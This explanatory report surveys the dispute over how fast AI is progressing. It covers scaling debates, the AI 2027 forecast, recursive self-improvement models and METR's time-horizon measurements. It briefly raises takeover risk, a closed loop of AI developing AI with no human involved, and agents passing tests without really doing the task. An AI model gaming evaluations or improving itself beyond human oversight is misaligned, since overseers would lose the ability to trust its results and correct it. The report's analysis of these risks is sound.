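# Is AI progressing as fast as its advocates claim? The public dispute and the evidence that could settle it

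## The three disputed questions: pace, jobs and catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people otherwise do by thinking. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public discussion of AI has been about large language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to answer questions, write programs or do mathematics. They have improved quickly, but well-informed people disagree about how quickly, whether the improvement is speeding up, and what it will mean for jobs and human safety.

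A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, whereas a chatbot only composes a reply. Some of the public confusion comes from blurring this distinction. *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* (Eadicicco, 2026) points out that people who plan holidays with a free chatbot and people who pay for coding agents use the same word for both. Researchers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart.

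Other terms describe systems that may or may not be built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in all areas, though there is no agreed precise definition. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, outperforms the best people. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam distinguishes narrow superhuman AI, which already exists in chess, Go and parts of formal mathematics, from broad superhuman AI, which does not.

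Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better AI systems, which then do the same. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be a so-called intelligence explosion. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and strong when the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball sees ample evidence of the weak form inside AI companies and almost none of the strong form.

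### What advocates and sceptics claim

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most prominent statements of the fast view. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which superhuman AI has a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, is more specific. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

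In 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years, with unemployment as high as 20%. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport contrasted that forecast with GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, and with the view of Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who in August 2025 called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

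Scepticism has changed since then. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 21 November 2026, Naam granted that current models are impressive but argued that test results greatly overstate what the models accomplish in real work. In September he had said that he expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. He doubts only that AI will improve itself in a runaway process, and estimates that its contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger before that process could sustain itself.

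These statements are largely about different things. Marcus judged a product, Amodei forecast unemployment, and Lifland and colleagues forecast what an AI will be able to do. The dispute is easier to follow as three questions: how fast capability grows, meaning what an AI system can do when tested; how much employment changes; and whether the outcome is catastrophic, meaning mass death or people losing control of their own affairs.

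### Why one answer does not fix the others

Someone who expects models to outperform most experts within three years can still expect employment to change slowly, if firms need a decade to reorganise around the new tools, and can think the risk of catastrophe is low, if people keep enough oversight of what the models do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, comes close to this combination in a note of September 2026. He predicts that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs will produce no sudden break. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He also thinks that rising capability need not make the world less safe as long as that human bottleneck remains, but he worries about a closed loop in which AI develops AI with nobody involved.

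People can also agree about catastrophe while disagreeing about pace. Investors such as Marc Andreessen want AI to advance faster and dismiss warnings of catastrophe as the product of a doomsday "cult", according to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on AI, also finds the warnings overblown. But in early 2025 he was telling reporters that making language models larger would never be enough to reach human-level AI (Barfield, *Startups and academics clash*, 2025).

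Yoshua Bengio, who shared that award with LeCun, has warned of AI's dangers for years. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports that he also told The Guardian there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", although he considers a stall the less likely outcome. Concern about catastrophe also doesn't require a short timetable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that AGI would deserve serious planning even if it came much later than company leaders expect, much as people would prepare for even a chance of aliens landing by 2030.

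AI's effect on jobs does not necessarily track either its pace of progress or the risk of catastrophe. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks generative AI will remake advertising, search and software, and says that people can think so without believing in AGI. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. A disaster that soon would come before most employers had reorganised anything, so stable employment figures would be very weak evidence against it.

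The three questions are connected. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the fast view as three steps: AI automates most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback quickly produces superintelligence, and superintelligence transforms the world far faster than electricity or the internet did. Someone who accepts all three will expect large effects on jobs and a serious risk of catastrophe. But each step could fail separately, and each combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams, who considers himself a sceptic, thinks the strongest sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale. If he is right, people could still lose their jobs or face a catastrophe if progress is slower, but there would be more time to respond.

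### Capability, use and effect

A second source of confusion is that people cite three different kinds of fact as evidence of "progress": test scores, use at work, and effects on the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain between a rise in capability and a change in society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, and that many things can slow the move from development to deployment. In both the guide and the Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means something like electricity, which was transformative but gradual. Economists call the spread of a technology into everyday use diffusion.

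Programming is the clearest case so far of AI being highly capable and widely used while its effect is modest, or at least hard to see. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all code, software output would soar and engineers would become obsolete. According to Narayanan, many companies had more or less reached that point by September 2026, but they still needed their engineers. They released software moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were any better off.

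Models can also perform worse in use than tests suggest. Naam calculates from Google's and OpenAI's own data that models used inside the companies succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. At OpenAI, test scores would predict the same success rate on tasks about 33 times longer. Part of that gap arises because the test measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist doing familiar work may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would not explain the whole gap, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

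The forecast by Lifland and colleagues about white-collar work concerns AI that *can* automate the work. Forecasters have a poorer record on whether employers would then buy the AI, trust it and dismiss their staff. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social ones mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

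### Level, rate and acceleration

"AI is progressing fast" can mean that models are already very good (a high level), that they improve a lot each year (a high rate), or that each year's improvement is larger than the last (acceleration). Suppose an index of capability rises from 100 to 115, 130 and 145 in successive years. It gains 15 points every year, so progress is steady, even if 145 is an impressive score. If the index instead goes from 100 to 115 to 145, gaining 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, progress has accelerated.

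When a quantity grows by doubling, its growth accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. The best-known such quantity is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it gains 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, reaching 16 hours. This is ordinary exponential growth, because the doubling time has not changed. Williams reports that for certain software tasks at 50% success, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Yearly growth therefore rose from roughly threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold.

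The two kinds of measure can describe the same events. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By a rule of thumb that Naam cites, a five-point rise in the index corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. If the index rose by a steady 15 points a year, the horizon would therefore double every four months. The index would appear on a chart as a straight line and the horizon as a steepening curve, but neither would show acceleration. Acceleration would mean a faster rate, such as 30 points a year, at which the horizon would double every two months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported acceleration of this kind at Anthropic in November 2026. The new rate was roughly twice the earlier one, though anything from 1.3 to 3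 times would fit.

### From the "wall" to the alarm of autumn 2026

The public dispute was first about the pace of progress. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was "hitting a wall", a phrase that Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* credits to him. The argument became prominent again in November 2024. AI companies had been relying on scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) relayed reports from OpenAI employees that the company's next flagship model, Orion, would improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, perhaps the most influential proponent of scaling, told Reuters that its gains had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, "There is no wall". Platformer's *AI companies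 hit a scaling wall* interpreted his reply as a denial of what the reports implied, though not necessarily of each report.

In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (February 2025), Marcus treated the continuing absence of GPT-5 as the best evidence for his view. Academics seemed to share his doubts about scaling. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, though they could think so and still expect models to go on improving for years.

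GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. New Scientist saw a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In The New Yorker, Newport argued that the leaps up to GPT-4 had come from pretraining, in which a model absorbs a vast amount of text. When larger pretraining runs began to bring smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Scores on specific benchmarks then went up, he wrote, but the broad leaps in practical usefulness stopped.

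Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* answered that the critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 in comparison with much older technology. It argued that they were also misled by benchmarks on which scores were already too high to rise much. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4. GPT-5 added only a few points, but no model could have gained another 42 points from there. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

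METR put the time horizon at 50% success at nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was on trend, at least on this measure. Obsolete read the same figures as a relative slowdown, since a 33-fold gain was followed by a 27-fold one, but the first gain took 34 months and the second took 29.

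The disappointing launch was soon treated as evidence about jobs and catastrophe as well as pace. Two days after it, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI.

Programmers changed their minds first. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 seemed to have crossed a threshold, after which they could handle much harder coding problems. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents basically did not work before December and basically had worked since. These are personal accounts, not measurements, but some came from sceptics such as Max Woolf, who had been setting coding agents months-long tasks in the hope that they would fail, and found that they kept succeeding.

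Forecasters were pushing their dates back at the time. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had done so. By autumn, AI had helped to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November. Within days Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

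The critics who replied to him had mostly stopped claiming that AI progress was hitting a wall. Ball accepted that progress over the coming year might be faster than any so far, but disputed whether METR's findings showed anything beyond weak recursion. Mother Jones noted that even most people who fear an AI takeover still thought the extreme risks were a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on 18 November, Mowshowitz, who was himself alarmed, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were beginning to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

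## The theoretical case for rapid and for gradual change

The belief that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 depends on an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the process also has to repeat, a step Good left implicit.

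Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that AI already helps improve AI. People disagree about how much each improvement contributes to the next, and about how much progress depends on the world outside AI companies.

### The chain in AI 2027

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over the coding and then most of the research. By mid-2027 its algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI's help. It then builds a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

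Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the calculation behind the story in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best programmer but thirty times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run thirty copies for every human researcher. They then estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence from there if nobody increased the computing power used for training.

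For each step they estimate two numbers. One is how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help. The other is a progress multiplier, meaning how many weeks of unaided progress in algorithms the company makes in one week with AI. Their median estimates are these:

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
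| Superhuman coder | 5 | about 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researchers, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

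In the first step, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so work that would take people four years takes about four months. The later steps would take people far longer, but the multiplier grows even faster, so each of those steps also takes only months.

The result therefore depends heavily on the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Most of the fivefold gain would come from using the same chips better. For instance, the team with the most urgent project could use all the chips for a while, and agents could catch bugs before an experiment starts.

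The multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher comes partly from informal polls. Extrapolating from these, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of their present computing power would work at 40% of their present pace. A researcher who thinks thirty times faster on the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they estimate cuts the thirtyfold gain to about sevenfold. Having thirty times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the result, to 26, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Another method gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

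These are guesses, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge, and their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's revision of its original model, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point. The group's forecast of November 2026 has since moved the dates forward again.

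### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how earlier technologies spread. They divide the path from discovery to effect on society into invention, innovation, adoption and adaptation, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan uses software as the example. Large language models are the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is the innovation. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and institutions reorganise around what the technology makes possible.

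At the invention stage, the limit is how quickly researchers find new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think that researchers must solve many fundamental problems before AI systems can recursively improve themselves, and that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

Developers turning an invention into a product face the capability-reliability gap, discussed in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay. An agent that can do a task may still fail at it too often to be useful. To close the gap, developers may need to let the agent fail in real conditions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two resulting delays, using self-driving cars and travel-booking agents as examples. Developers have to wait for the data to accumulate, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

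Adoption is slow because people have to learn what a product can do. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly any ChatGPT users were using "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, nearly a year after the first of them came out. Their use rose dramatically only when GPT-5 began to switch models automatically. Adaptation can take much longer, since it often requires organisations to restructure or governments to change the law. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

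None of this would stop an AI company from building something extraordinarily capable in private. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that very general ability is a property of a system and its environment together. In their view, a company could not produce it in the laboratory by making language models larger, because the system would have to learn from real-world feedback, which takes time. Second Thoughts supports this by noting that much of what an organisation knows is missing from the training data, because it is either a trade secret or unwritten knowledge of "how we do things here".

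This argument is weaker for what Naam calls highly verifiable domains, such as formal mathematics, where a computer can generate unlimited problems and check the answers without involving anyone else. If AI research is mostly like that, an AI company could complete the AI 2027 chain before the outside world had adapted to any of it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and thinks AI research closely resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because both reward persistence in pursuing many easy gains.

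AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and end with models so capable that any present estimate of what AI cannot do will no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

### When a feedback loop runs away and when it fades

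Both expectations about self-improvement fit into one small economic model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard 1995 model of innovation to algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

Every such gain affects the search for the next one in two ways. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones. But better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity: the percentage change in the pace of discovery when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and the supply of chips held fixed. The sum of the two elasticities, *s*, determines what happens:

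speed of improvement = constant × (efficiency)ˢ

If *s* is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth gradually fades. In each case, a doubling takes 2 to the power (1 − *s*) times as long as the one before.

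Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and that *s* would be 0.3 without AI's help, which is below 1, as in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If AI's help adds 1.2, *s* rises to 1.5. The first four doublings then take about 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, so efficiency rises sixteenfold in 31 months. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 41 months. The formula therefore gives infinite efficiency at that point, an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. A real system would hit some limit before then, but it could already have changed enormously.

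If AI's help instead adds only 0.2, for a total of 0.5, the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, and the same sixteenfold rise needs more than seven years. AI still helps, since without it the doublings would lengthen even faster. But it would have to add 0.7, or 3.5 times as much, to bring *s* up to 1 and make the loop sustain itself.

Progress can be very fast even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because AI companies keep adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that training compute, the computing power used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that technological progress in general can accelerate in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that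 enough people work in parallel and build on each other's results. Acceleration is therefore evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if faster growth in staff, chips or spending doesn't explain it.

### Tasks that resist automation, and limited computing power

The value of *s* can change. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that one 10 times as efficient, total computing needs fall to 55%, and overall efficiency rises 1.8 times. A hundredfold improvement raises it 1.98 times, and the overall gain stays below 2 however much that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which *s* exceeds 1 for a while and then falls because the part that AI cannot improve now accounts for most of the computing. A process can also be near its own limit. For example, software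 that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, gives negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers as its example of a task that resists automation. The article also shows that such examples are unreliable, since designing new algorithms seemed one of the jobs safer from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

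Computing power could be the tighter limit. AI companies use most of their research computing on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of what OpenAI used in 2024. If a million automated researchers each need chips to test their ideas, most of the ideas will have to wait. If they can choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, they can make more progress with the same chips. Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's authors, and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their results were inconclusive, so one of the most important numbers in the debate is still unknown.

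The supply of chips can also grow as AI improves. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power, and AI can help design and build the chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* treats software, chip design and chip production as three separate loops, and gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself if nobody deliberately slows it. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

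### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1.

The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. They assume that each triples every year, so the ratio is 1. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that every doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6.5 in the units of their formula. The third, how much one more point of capability adds to research effort, has hardly been measured, so they calculate that it would have to be about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

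For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the gain the loop requires. The authors think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

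Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. The paper lists estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If the true figure is tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were true of Anthropic's researchers, the gain per point would be 2 to 4%, and the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

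In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They wrote that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. They listed several reasons an acceleration might fade, found none overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

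Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which is somewhat more pessimistic than even METR's survey figures would imply. He bases this mainly on diminishing returns. As Noahpinion summarises the argument, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, while continued acceleration requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but he thinks an AI that did all the research would face the same diminishing returns, and that only a major conceptual breakthrough would change that. He also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's November report of an acceleration at Anthropic, most of which it attributes to AI, is evidence against that claim.

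An AI company could try to make up for a weak loop by running enormous numbers of agents. More agents can certainly solve many problems sooner. But in the experiments Naam reviews in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, they add much less to the ability to solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. He argues that studies predicting an explosion assume far larger gains.

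This objection applies to some forecasts of rapid change more than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect only a threefold gain from thirty times as many researchers. They rely much more on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave them a median estimate that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as its median employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sharp drop in returns at the top of the human range, and they think the most intelligent possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on that extrapolation. If the returns to taste diminish steeply above the human level, the later steps of AI 2027 would take years or decades.

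### What both camps accept, and what divides them

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology turned out to have almost no strong disagreements about the near future, which surprised both teams when they looked for some at a two-day workshop in July 2025. Their joint statement in Asterisk defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until roughly that point. When AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up without exploding. They also agree that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

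Both camps thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 camp agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, at least, that expectation has already proved wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field.

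"AI 2027" accepts that the gap between benchmarks and useful work is important, but argues that it is small enough for some tests of research engineering to indicate how close AI research is to being automated. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that high scores reveal little about whether AI can replace a software engineer, and expects people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

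They also disagree about where strong AGI can come from. *AI 2027* expects it to emerge inside AI companies, with progress accelerating dramatically once AI research is fully automated. *AI as Normal Technology* expects a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold strong AGI back. It concedes that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

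Both groups could be partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who mix the two worldviews risk contradicting themselves, but Cunningham and colleagues describe a consistent mixture. AI progress might accelerate rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, including optimising algorithms and much of mathematics, while AI's broader economic usefulness grows at the old pace because data for messier work remains scarce. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all tasks, although a narrow system might discover a learning method that quickly makes it general.

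## Tests of how long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is probably the most closely watched measure of AI progress. It mainly covers tasks whose results a computer can check, which is where Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for the best score, and Wall Street investors search METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading. METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money.

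METR designed the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to track AI progress over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs six years later. No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and measured each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

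### From task times to a horizon

The first version, which METR published in March 2025, had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* counts 66 tasks that take people one to 30 seconds, 97 that take about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes one of the longer tasks, in which a programmer has to match payments that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

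To get these times, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, a researcher or other expert estimates its length.

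Next, METR gives an AI model the tools it needs to act as an agent and has it attempt each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, each scored as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent passed without really doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry gives the formula, which is simplest in terms of odds, the number of successes for every failure:

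odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)ᵇ

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the results. Suppose an imaginary model attempts tasks of six lengths, 100 times each:

| Time a person needs | Successes in 100 attempts | Successes on the fitted curve |
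|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90 | 89 |
| 30 minutes | 79 | 80 |
| 1 hour | 65 | 67 |
| 2 hours | 51 | 50 |
| 4 hours | 32 | 33 |
| 8 hours | 21 | 20 |

The best fit has *h* at about two hours and *b* at about 1. The model is as likely to succeed as to fail on a two-hour task, so its 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. With *b* at 1, the task has to be a quarter as long to reach those odds, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

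If *b* were 0.6, the curve would be flatter. The 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes. Real models can have curves about this flat. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, are 12 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%.

METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so they are not independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, also writing for METR, points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

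A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

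### The record from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and retested some of the models. On the new version, horizons had doubled about every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

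Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a score of around 16 hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Marcus described an online panic over the score in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

METR then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

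The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of seven months therefore multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten. At the older seven-month rate, a model with a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the summer of 2029. At the newer 3.6-month rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 would reach it in about September 2027.

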